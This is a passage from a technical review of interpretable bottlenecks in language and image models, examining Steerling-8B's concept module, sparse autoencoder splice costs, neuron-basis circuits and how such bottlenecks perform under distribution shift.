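$$\frac{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}.$$

Steerling-8B scored 0.876 after mid-training, but this figure combines the contributions of named and unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much the model relies on the named ones. If named concepts contribute 1 to a token's score, unknown concepts 6 and the residual 1, the measure is 0.875, although named concepts account for only an eighth of the total. The measure is also 0.875 if named concepts contribute 6, unknown concepts 1 and the residual 1.

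Because the measure uses absolute values, it also doesn't account for contributions that cancel. If the named concepts add 5, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the measure is 0.91, even though the first two cancel and the score comes entirely from the residual.

A more direct test would be to measure the finished model's loss without the residual, then again with the unknown concepts also removed. The two increases in loss would show how much prediction depends on each part, in the same units used for the other bottlenecks. The second increase would probably overstate the loss for a model built to use only named concepts, because this model never trained with them alone, but it would still be far more informative than 0.876.

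### Do larger models become easier to interpret?

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) goes beyond claiming a small penalty and argues that these models become more interpretable as they grow. In the sweep, all four of the company's measures improved with compute. More parameters mainly helped the models detect concepts and keep the known and unknown parts separate, while more text mainly helped the concept vectors match their names.

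These trends are encouraging, but some of the measures are weak. Steerling-8B's concept loss is 0.002, but a low loss is easy to achieve because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. Suppose 10 of the 33,732 concepts are present, in line with the 10 to 15 tags per passage that Atlas started from. A detector that gave every concept the same small probability, regardless of the text, would score 0.0027. Precision and recall for individual concepts would be much more informative.

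Whether Steerling-8B separates its known and unknown parts better than expected depends on the formula used for the prediction. Guide Labs reports that it did better than predicted, with an independence loss of 1.55 against 2.16 (lower is better), using a formula based on total compute alone. A formula that treats parameters and text separately fits the small diffusion models better, explaining 94% of the variation instead of 75%. It predicted a loss of 0.62, which would mean that Steerling-8B's known and unknown parts are much more entangled than expected. Instruction tuning then raised the model's loss to 2.86.

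Under the formula based on compute alone, the share of a diffusion model's prediction that passes through concepts approaches 100%, but under the better-fitting formula it levels off at about 86%. The residual might therefore never go away.

### Do the concept labels have causal force?

A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This concern applies to the module because its three parts always add up to h, so a change in a concept's estimated strength produces an equal and opposite change in the residual and leaves the prediction unchanged. In ordinary use, replacing the estimates with random numbers would not change the model's text, but it would make the explanations meaningless.

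Changing a concept's strength affects the output only if the user holds the residual fixed. The scores then change exactly as the explanation implies, which is an advantage over a label attached after training. But the scores would change this way for any sum, so this doesn't show that the model used the concept to compute its hidden state.

Steering gives some evidence that the transformer itself uses the concept vectors. It adds a concept's vector to the hidden state over several layers, so the vector can affect later computation as well as the final sum. But after the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts tested never activated at any steering strength the team tried.

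The team then trained the model to respond to steering, and the rating for the concept's presence rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, while text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. In a smaller test, this extra training changed five benchmark scores by at most 1.6 percentage points, so it reduced performance little, if at all.

That training directly rewarded the model for activating the concept and for using words associated with it. The improvement shows that the model learned to respond to the added vector. Removing a concept that the model activated on its own would be a better test of whether it also relies on that vector without steering.

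### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), Pietro Barbiero and colleagues derive interpretable designs from explicit premises. They claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people have designed interpretable models.

Much of the performance loss that seems to come from interpretability depends on design choices. Koh's results varied with the choice of concepts, which differed between the bird and knee tasks, and with whether training was separate or joint, even when the concepts were the same. Adding a residual to the 1.5-billion-parameter language model recovered a large part of its performance.

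But the residual improved performance by letting through information that no concept describes. Joint training probably helped the bird classifier partly through leakage. In both cases, the better score came with a weaker guarantee about what the explanation covers. If the list of concepts is fixed and their values are strictly limited, any relevant information outside the list must raise the lowest achievable loss, however the rest of the model is designed.

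A better list of concepts might leave out so little that the increase is negligible, as may have happened with the knee X-rays. Like Rudin's argument about near-best models, this possibility is a reason to keep looking for such a list. Nobody has yet shown one for general text, where even 33,732 named concepts and three times as many unknown ones still needed the residual.

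## Inserting a sparse autoencoder into a finished model

The bottlenecks described so far all change the network that makes the predictions, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't have to. Researchers train it separately on hidden states recorded from a finished model, then read its units while the model runs as before, so users see no drop in performance. A loss gap appears only when a researcher makes the model run on the autoencoder's reconstruction of its hidden states. The gap gives a rough idea of how much the readable description leaves out.

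Training Gemma Scope, an open collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, took about 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, according to *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026).

### From hidden state to active units

An autoencoder with n units turns a hidden state h into a list of activations z, and then into a reconstruction $\hat{h}$:

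$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives each unit a score, and the top-k rule keeps the k highest. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one unit's direction. The reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is the sum of the active units' directions, each multiplied by its unit's score, plus a constant vector b. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$. The n directions form the autoencoder's *dictionary*, and n is usually many times the number of dimensions in the hidden state.

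Suppose the hidden state is (3, 5), b is zero, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder takes the dot product of the state with each direction, the scores are 3, 5 and 5.8. With k = 1, it keeps only the largest score, so the reconstruction is 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64). The squared error is 0.36, about 1% of the state's squared length.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used a different sparsity rule in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They passed the scores through a ReLU and added a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. A stronger penalty gave sparser activations but less accurate reconstructions. This kind of penalty also shrinks every activation towards zero, including those that ought to be strong, which is one reason Gao and colleagues preferred top-k. Gemma Scope uses a third rule,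 JumpReLU, which sets a unit's activation to zero unless its score exceeds a learned threshold, so the number of active units can vary from token to token.

A sparse autoencoder that activates a fixed number of units, k, is likely to use too many for simple text and too few for complex text. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) sets k from an estimate of the text's complexity. In one example, k ranged from 103 to 394. These autoencoders reconstructed hidden states better than fixed-sparsity ones across ten language models.

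### Why 98% recovered can be a large loss gap

When an autoencoder is spliced into the residual stream, information from earlier layers can reach later ones only through the autoencoder. This constraint is stricter than the one in the codebook models, which kept a continuous residual stream.

Written as a formula, the loss-recovered score is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

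Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 2.40 nats, and zeroing one layer reduces it to uniform guessing, with a loss of ln 50,000 ≈ 10.82. The difference is 8.42 nats, so a sparse autoencoder that recovers 98% of that difference still leaves the loss 0.17 nats above the original, which raises perplexity by 18%. On the scaling curve used earlier, a dense model could reach this higher loss with about a third of the original compute. A gap of 0.84 nats, which more than doubles perplexity, would still count as 90% recovery.

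The 98.2% score reported earlier for GPT-4 makes a large gap look small in the same way. It came from a single autoencoder inserted five-sixths of the way through the network.

### Dictionary size and the number of active units

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of autoencoders trained on GPT-4. They expressed the error as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average hidden state, so 0 is perfect and 1 is useless:

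$$\text{error} = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second depends only on k. Putting in some typical values gives the following errors.

| Active units (k) | 131,072 units | 16.8 million units | Second term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

A dictionary 128 times larger lowers the error by only about 30%. At that size, the second term makes up two-thirds of the error at k = 32 and three-quarters at k = 128. The values for 16.8 million units are extrapolations, because Gao and colleagues didn't have the compute to train an autoencoder of that size to convergence. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same k.

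The second term can't be a permanent lower limit. With an unlimited dictionary, even one active unit could rebuild any hidden state perfectly, because some direction in the dictionary would match that state's direction exactly. But such a dictionary would explain nothing, because it would only assign a serial number to each state.

An autoencoder's reconstruction error is closely related to the increase in the model's loss when the autoencoder is inserted. When Gao and colleagues held k (the number of active latents) fixed and varied only the dictionary size, the increase in loss closely followed a power law in the reconstruction error.

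They also tried to measure how well a model performs using only the parts that someone can explain. For each unit of an autoencoder in GPT-2 small, they automatically generated an explanation made of short token patterns, predicted the unit's activity from those patterns alone, and ran the model on the resulting reconstruction. This accounted for more of the model's performance than explaining only pairs of adjacent tokens. Large dictionaries with few active units did best, even though allowing more active units improves an ordinary reconstruction. Units that fire rarely are easier to describe with such patterns. An ordinary splice counts everything the units carry, explained or not, so it probably overstates how much of the model a person could account for.

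### Splice costs in newer models

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the loss gap from splicing a sparse autoencoder into each of nine models. The last column gives the gap when the first principal component of the hidden state, the direction along which the states vary most, bypasses the autoencoder.

| Model | Original loss | Loss gap | Gap with one direction restored |
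|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

The standard splices raise perplexity by between 8% and 27%, with no steady trend by model size. The Pythia models share a vocabulary and training text, so the increase in loss can be expressed as a difference in model size. With one autoencoder spliced in, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.205, slightly worse than the intact Pythia-1.4B, so the splice cancels the benefit of almost five times as many parameters. The splice degrades Pythia-1.4B much less, and it remains far better than the intact Pythia-160M.

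Inserting a sparse autoencoder also lowers benchmark scores. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) tested three Gemma 2 models with an autoencoder inserted, and again after briefly training each model to work with it.

| Model | Test | Original | Spliced | Spliced and adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MMLU | 49.3 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HellaSwag | 55.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
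| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 70.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | HellaSwag | 61.2 | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | MMLU | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | HellaSwag | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.7 |

Random guessing scores 25 on both tests. On MMLU, inserting the autoencoder removes 21% of the smallest model's margin over guessing, 13% of the middle one's and less than 3% of the largest one's. On HellaSwag, the corresponding figures are 14%, 8% and 11%, which show no steady decline with model size. The standard errors are at most half a point, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference between the two tests.

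Chen and colleagues adapted the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. They also froze the autoencoder, and trained the additions on 15 million tokens to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the original model's. This removed 30% to 55% of the loss gap across the Gemma Scope autoencoders they tried, leaving a gap of 0.01 to 0.17 nats.

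Adapting the model to the autoencoder hardly changed interpretability. Chen and colleagues checked this with SAEBench, which tests how useful autoencoder units are for tasks such as detecting known properties and removing a bias from a classifier. After adaptation, one autoencoder's automated explanation score went from 0.832 to 0.830, and its score for detecting a property with a single unit rose from 0.732 to 0.760. The same units can therefore produce quite different loss gaps, depending on how well the rest of the model has adjusted to them. Lower loss also doesn't guarantee more useful units. Chen and colleagues cite SAEBench's finding that no sparsity rule is clearly best on practical tasks, although the newer rules achieve better combinations of sparsity and loss.

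### Several autoencoders at once

Inserting one autoencoder measures what a single layer's units fail to capture. Tracing a computation through the network requires units at many layers, and the damage grows much faster than the number of autoencoders inserted. Chen and colleagues inserted up to 15 autoencoders into Llama-3.1-8B, each with 131,072 units, of which 50 were active. The loss was 3.55 nats (a perplexity of about 35) with three autoencoders, at layers 10, 20 and 30, and 7.83 nats (a perplexity of about 2,500) with seven, at every fourth layer from 4 to 28.

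The loss depends on more than the number of autoencoders inserted. Chen and colleagues reported a loss of almost 10 nats with five autoencoders, at layers 6 to 30. That is higher than the loss with seven, and higher than that of a model that ignores context and predicts each token from its overall frequency.

One likely reason for the rapid growth is that each autoencoder was trained on the hidden states of an intact model. Once the first is inserted, the later ones receive distorted states unlike those they trained on, so their own errors get larger. Adapting the model with all the autoencoders in place reduced the loss from 3.55 to 2.45 nats with three autoencoders and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven. The adapted model with three autoencoders had a lower loss than the unadapted model with one.

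As with codebooks, though, the adapted model is different from the original. Researchers who need to trace the original usually add back an *error term* at each layer, the difference between the true hidden state and its reconstruction. This fully restores the model's performance, but the error term carries information around the autoencoder in a form people can't read, much like the residual in Steerling-8B.

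Kravets and colleagues tried a milder constraint on several layers. They trained a component that feeds images into a frozen language model, and penalised it when autoencoders trained on text reconstructed the resulting hidden states badly. With Gemma-2-2B, penalising the first five layers kept benchmark scores closest to those without any penalty. Accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about images, fell from 43.5% to 42.1% with one image encoder. With the same encoder and Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 41.0% to 51.6%. The language model never ran on the reconstructions, so these scores don't include any loss from splicing. They show that making hidden states easier to reconstruct can have little effect on performance, and can sometimes improve it.

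### Training on the model's predictions

Reconstruction error counts every direction in the hidden state equally, whether or not later layers use it. Suppose one feature has a squared length of 4 and dropping it raises the loss by 0.01 nats, while another has a squared length of 1 and dropping it raises the loss by 0.20. If only one can be active, an autoencoder that minimises reconstruction error keeps the first.

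In 2024 Dan Braun and colleagues proposed *end-to-end* training, which changes the objective. The autoencoder's reconstruction passes through the remaining layers of the frozen model, and training minimises the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the model's original ones. The autoencoder can then use its few active units to represent whatever affects the output.

Chen and colleagues compared the two objectives with 64 active units. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training brought the spliced model's loss down to 2.60 nats in 59 hours but never to 2.59. End-to-end training reached 2.60 in 37 hours and 2.57 in 243 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, end-to-end training reached 2.67 after 213 hours, while ordinary training never got as low as 2.73. End-to-end training therefore lowered the loss by over 0.02 nats more than ordinary training did on Gemma, and by over 0.06 more on Llama. The full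 benefit may be larger, because these runs might not have converged even after more than a week, and the researchers didn't tune the learning rate.

End-to-end training is slow partly because each step has to pass the gradient back through the language model, while ordinary training needs only stored hidden states. Training an ordinary autoencoder and then adapting the model to it was much faster, reaching a loss of 2.57 on Gemma-2-2B in 12 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, end-to-end training still achieved the lowest final loss.

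A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a better description of the original computation. Braun and colleagues were concerned that an autoencoder trained only on the output could produce unfamiliar hidden states that lead to the right prediction through a different computation. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) introduces *sparse-to-sparse* training, which ties the units more closely to the layers in between. It first trains the last layer's units to match the model's output, then works backwards, training each earlier layer's units to predict those of the next layer. Chen and colleagues checked whether their adapted models had changed how they computed predictions, and found that the hidden states after the inserted autoencoder moved slightly closer to the original ones.

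### Is the leftover error noise or missing features?

The part of a hidden state that an autoencoder fails to rebuild could be random variation or features the dictionary lacks. Gao and colleagues suggest noise as one possible reason for the second term in their formula, since a larger dictionary helps very little with unstructured variation. The missing part could also be structure that isn't a sum of a few directions.

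But noise that the model ignores can't explain the loss gap, because removing it would increase the reconstruction error without changing the model's predictions. There is evidence for at least three other causes.

The first is that the later layers weren't trained on reconstructed states. In the Gemma Scope experiments, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the autoencoder, so those layers received the same information as before. The loss gap still shrank by 30% to 55%. In the earlier decomposition, that part of the gap was excess loss from poor decoding, not missing information. Adapting only the next layer achieved 88% of the improvement, which suggests that a fairly simple correction is enough for most of it.

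Missing features are another cause. End-to-end training lowers the loss without allowing any more active units, so ordinary training must leave out some information the model uses. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) trained a series of autoencoders, each on the error left by the ones before it. Together they reconstructed hidden states better than one large autoencoder with the same total number of units. If the leftover error had been pure noise, the later autoencoders would have had little to learn. However, an ensemble also has more units active at once than any of its members, which would lower the error anyway. OpenAI thought capturing all of GPT-4's features might take billions or trillions of units, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts*.

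The third cause is poor reconstruction of a few very strong components. Letting a single direction bypass the autoencoder removed 44% of the loss gap in Qwen-2.5-7B, but less than 1% in Pythia-70M.

So noise may well account for a large share of the squared error, while the loss gap comes mostly from these other problems. Two of them can be fixed without a larger dictionary: layers that haven't adapted to the autoencoder, and strong components that it reconstructs badly.

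### Could ordinary neurons do as well?

Researchers accept reconstruction error because they expect autoencoder units to give simpler explanations than the model's own neurons. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that circuits made of feedforward neurons are as small as those made of autoencoder units. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

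Arora and colleagues' main test is subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the preference for the right verb. They kept the neurons with the highest estimated contributions and tested this circuit on 40 new pairs, with every other neuron fixed at its average activation.

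*Faithfulness* is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that the circuit preserves, measured from a baseline in which every neuron is fixed at its average. *Completeness* is the share that remains when the circuit is fixed at its averages and the rest of the network runs normally, so lower is better. With about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 feedforward neurons, faithfulness was close to 1 and completeness close to 0. The completeness test rules out a failure that some pruned circuits had, in which the full model could manage without the circuit.

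Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because many of them used the feedforward block's output, which mixes all the neurons together, as the "neuron" baseline. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. One plausible reason is that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons, while nothing encourages them to line up with the coordinates of the output.

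The second choice is how to score each neuron's contribution. With integrated gradients, a standard method that averages gradients along a path between two inputs, circuits made of neurons were still somewhat larger than those made of autoencoder units. The difference disappeared when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear operations with linear approximations while computing the scores. They tested the resulting circuits in the original model, so the approximation affected only which neurons they picked. The comparison also favored the autoencoders, since their circuits could include the unreadable error term.

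A second experiment used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the method found 257 important neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the model. The researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Steering any group except the one for the general idea of a state changed the model's top answer. In most of the 50 questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

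These results show that a few hundred neurons can control a behaviour, but not that a person can interpret them. A neuron with several unrelated meanings can belong to a small circuit if only one of those meanings comes up in the test sentences. The researchers chose 23 of 257 neurons for their clear descriptions, so those 23 don't show how clear the others are. They also excluded 12 neurons from the circuits by hand. When they counted connections as well as neurons, it took about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

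Autoencoders may still be worth their reconstruction error if their units are much easier to understand one at a time. Cunningham and colleagues found that autoencoder units had far higher explanation scores than the raw coordinates of the residual stream, though the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. But those coordinates, like the feedforward outputs, are a weak baseline. A better test would compare circuits of neurons with circuits of autoencoder units that do the same task equally well, applying the same explanation scoring to random samples from each.

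## Performance on data unlike the training data

Nearly all reported loss gaps were measured on test data similar to the training data. Under *distribution shift*, when the test data differ from the training data, the same bottleneck could perform better or worse than those gaps suggest.

A network with an interpretable bottleneck could do better on data unlike its training data, because networks learn accidental patterns along with useful ones. For example, a classifier that recognises cats by the texture of their fur does well on photographs and badly on line drawings. If a bottleneck removes texture, the classifier has to use shape, which works for both.

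A network with a bottleneck could do worse on data unlike its training data because training only favors keeping features that reduce the loss on the training data. Suppose a feature is on for one training token in a million, and dropping it adds 2 nats to the loss whenever it is on. The average training loss then rises by 0.000002 nats, which is too small to notice. In a new dataset where the feature is on for one token in 100, the average loss rises by 0.02 nats, and dropping many such features could add up to a large gap.

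"Transfer" can also mean several things. A model transfers if its predictions stay good on new data. An autoencoder's reconstruction transfers if it still rebuilds the hidden states accurately. A unit's meaning transfers if the unit still fires on the property it is named for. One kind of transfer can happen without the others. For example, a language model might predict legal documents well while a unit labelled "tennis" fires on every mention of a court.

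### Image classifiers that see only codes

The best controlled evidence that bottlenecks improve transfer comes from four studies published in 2021 and 2022. These studies were designed to make networks more robust or easier to train, not more readable, so they mainly test the effect of compression.

In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) studied transformers that classify images. These models cut an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and treat each patch as a token. Mao's team trained a separate network to replace each patch with one of 1,024 codes. A code carries 10 bits, while the raw pixels of a patch take up 6,144. One version of the classifier received only the codes, which makes them a true bottleneck, and another also received the pixels. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a mid-sized model trained on ImageNet,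 a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Test images | Pixels only | Codes only | Codes and pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 78.73 | 78.67 | 79.48 |
| Newly collected photographs | 67.34 | 66.52 | 68.05 |
| Sketches | 28.60 | 39.10 | 34.59 |
| Art and cartoons | 38.15 | 48.82 | 44.77 |
| Photographs restyled as paintings | 10.39 | 22.19 | 19.38 |
| Photographs that mislead classifiers | 16.92 | 14.77 | 17.20 |

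Both expectations hold for the same model. The strict bottleneck adds more than 10 points on sketches, cartoons and restyled photographs, where shape is a better guide than texture. It loses about 2 points on misleading photographs and does slightly worse on images corrupted by effects such as fog and blur. When Mao and colleagues turned the codes back into pictures, the shapes were mostly right, but the decoder had added much of the fine texture itself. The missing detail hurt a smaller model more, lowering its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 75.21% to 72.42%.

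To check whether the extra network that produces the codes helped in some other way, the researchers replaced the classifier's codes with continuous features from another image network, and the gain in robustness disappeared.

After pretraining on a much larger set of images, the bottleneck's gain on sketches shrank from 10.5 points to 6.9, while its loss on misleading photographs grew from 2.2 points to 10.0. The image resolution and the number of codes also changed, so the extra data may not fully explain these results. But a model that has seen more varied images probably relies less on accidental texture, so there is less of that reliance for a bottleneck to reduce.

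### Discrete messages and stored answers

In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (2021), Liu, Lamb and colleagues split each message vector sent between parts of a network into segments and replaced each segment with the nearest code in a codebook shared by the whole network. They hoped the network could combine familiar codes in new ways when the situation changed.

In one task, the network trained on grid scenes with five objects and then predicted how objects would move in scenes with three or two. In another, it predicted movement in eight Atari games, starting from a different point in the game than in training. The discrete version had a higher average score in all eight games, but the size of the improvement varied. The score rose from 0.144 to 0.297 in Pong but only from 0.868 to 0.879 in Double Dunk. Liu and colleagues count six of the eight improvements as statistically significant,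 although only five of their reported p-values are below 0.05.

The researchers deliberately chose tasks that suited the method, in which communication matters and a message can be put in discrete terms, such as "something is blocking the way". They acknowledge that codes can limit what a network can express. The codes also raised a transformer's accuracy on questions about the relations between pairs of shapes from 76% to 88%, in a test that wasn't designed around a difference between training and test data. Some of the benefit may therefore have little to do with unfamiliar data.

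*Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (Träuble, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) studies a different kind of shift, in which the training data change over time. A network trained on cats and dogs, then on ships and trucks, tends to overwrite what it learned about cats and dogs. The paper's design uses a frozen image encoder and 256 codebooks, each with 4,096 fixed vectors called keys. Each key has a trainable *value*. For each image, the model selects the nearest key in each codebook and averages the 256 corresponding values to make its prediction. Training changes only the selected values, so learning new classes leaves most of the values learned for old classes unchanged.

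Träuble and colleagues trained the network on ten classes of small images, two classes at a time, without showing it earlier classes again. It reached 77.3% accuracy after training, compared with 71% for the only other method they knew of that could handle this setting. With a stronger encoder, it reached 91.3%. These figures show that the network forgot little, but the test images came from the same ten classes, so the results don't show how well it would handle images unlike the training data. The researchers acknowledge that such strong compression slightly lowers performance.

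If a shift in the data never changes which keys an input selects, it provably can't change the prediction either, so it adds nothing to the loss. This condition is hard to meet. If each of the 256 choices independently had a 1% chance of changing, all of them would stay the same only 8% of the time. Averaging the values reduces the effect of a few changes, but the guarantee no longer applies.

*Efficient Continual Learning for Small Language Models with a Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (2024) reports a related trade-off in a later version for text. Keys with 8 to 12 dimensions worked best. With fewer dimensions, inputs from different distributions were more likely to share a key by accident, and with more dimensions, the keys covered too little of the space.

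### Removing shortcuts from a language model

The fourth study, *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2021), added the noisy bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues to BERT, an older language model. The bottleneck sat between the sentence representation and the final classifier. The task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In datasets for this task, a model can often take a shortcut and guess the answer from the wording of the second sentence alone.

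The researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples from the SNLI dataset and tested it on 15 test sets. The bottleneck raised accuracy on 13 of them, and by 5.5 points on average across all 15. On SNLI itself, it raised accuracy by only 1.3 points. For models trained on a second dataset, the bottleneck's average gain was 3.8 points. Weight decay, a standard way to reduce overfitting, raised accuracy by about 1 point with either training dataset.

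They also tested whether the bottleneck had removed the shortcut. They froze each trained model and trained a new classifier to guess the answer from the second sentence alone. On SNLI's development set, the classifier was right 53.7% of the time with ordinary BERT and 36.7% with the bottleneck, close to the 33% expected from guessing. This supports the explanation that the model transfers better because it has lost an accidental pattern.

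The improvement is likely to be smaller in practice, because the researchers chose the bottleneck's settings separately for each target dataset, using labelled examples from it. That isn't possible when nobody knows what the new data will look like. Compression also may not account for all of the improvement. In separate tests on small datasets, adding the extra layer with no penalty on information produced more than half of the improvement. The advantage over ordinary BERT also shrank as training data grew, from 2.7 points with 200 SNLI examples to 0.4 with 6,000.

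### TopK language models

None of these experiments involved a language model trained from scratch. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, trained six such models with a top-k rule on the residual stream, which the codebook models and the ParityTransformer leave unrestricted. The rule keeps 64 numbers at the end of each sparse layer. In a model with a width of 2,048 and 16-bit numbers, this lowers the maximum information a hidden state can carry from 32,768 bits to about 1,430.

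Training begins without the restriction and brings it in gradually, a process called *annealing*. If f(x) is the hidden state after the layer's activation function, the layer outputs

$$y = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\big(f(x)\odot \text{mask}\big),$$

where the mask is 1 for the 64 largest entries and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The 64 largest always pass at full strength. The others pass at a fraction α of their strength, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first fifth of training. At α = 0.25, for example, a smaller entry of 2 becomes 0.5. Takahashi and colleagues report that annealing made training converge much better.

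The last two layers have no top-k rule. In an 8-layer model of width 1,024, perplexity on held-out text similar to the training data was 19.40 with every layer sparse, 17.06 with the last layer dense and 16.13 with the last two dense. An ordinary model reached 14.67. The dense layers recover much of the lost performance, but their states are not sparse.

In return, the units in the sparse layers respond to a narrower range of words. In most layers of the 24-layer models, a unit's activity was spread over the vocabulary as widely, on average, as if it were divided equally among about 400 to 1,100 words, compared with roughly 3,000 to 8,000 in ordinary models. Because a unit keeps its position from layer to layer, the researchers could also follow a unit for "work" as it spread during training from the lower layers to nearly all of them. Raising one such unit's activation changed the subject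 of the generated text, though some samples were barely coherent.

### A small gap at home and a larger one elsewhere

Each sparse model is compared with an ordinary model of the same width and depth, trained on the same 20 billion tokens of educational web text. This avoids the unequal training data that complicated the ParityTransformer's results. The table shows loss gaps in nats, converted from the reported perplexities. A negative gap means the sparse model did better. The table covers the LAMBADA last-word test, the Wikipedia articles of WikiText, and ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, mostly with four options.

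| Width | Layers | Gap, training-type text | Gap, LAMBADA | Gap, WikiText | ARC-Easy, ordinary → sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 0.09 | −0.41 | 1.22 | 50.0% → 30.9% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.88 | 55.6% → 29.8% |
| 1,024 | 24 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 56.3% → 30.5% |
| 2,048 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.14 | 58.1% → 33.7% |
| 2,048 | 16 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 61.3% → 35.5% |
| 2,048 | 24 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 64.1% → 32.6% |

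In the largest pair, the sparse model has a perplexity of 11.63 on training-type text, compared with 9.33 for the ordinary model. Closing that gap of 0.22 nats would take about 4.8 times as much compute, based on the scaling curve used earlier. The gap is wider on LAMBADA, where perplexity rises from 22.24 to 31.91, and on WikiText, where it rises from 11.73 to 21.98. Accuracy on ARC-Easy falls by 31 points. Guessing would score about 25%, so the sparse model loses roughly 80% of the ordinary model's margin over guessing. On HellaSwag it loses 77%.

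Takahashi and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the constraint "does not materially degrade language-model performance." They describe the accuracy differences in the largest pair as just a few points, but on some of the benchmarks that look unaffected, neither model does much better than guessing. On OpenBookQA, where guessing among four options would score about 25%, the sparse models score higher in all six pairs, but five of the six ordinary models score below 25%.

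The sparse models' one success is on LAMBADA. In the smallest pair, perplexity falls from 112.80 to 74.60 and accuracy rises from 23.7% to 30.2%. The sparse models are more accurate at all three depths when the width is 1,024, but less accurate at all three when it is 2,048. As with the image classifiers, the weaker models are the ones that benefit.

Takahashi and colleagues don't state whether their WikiText perplexity is per token or per word. If it is per word and a word averages 1.5 tokens, the gap in the largest pair is 0.42 nats per token, still almost twice the gap on text like the training data. LAMBADA scores only one word per passage, so its gaps are not directly comparable with the others.

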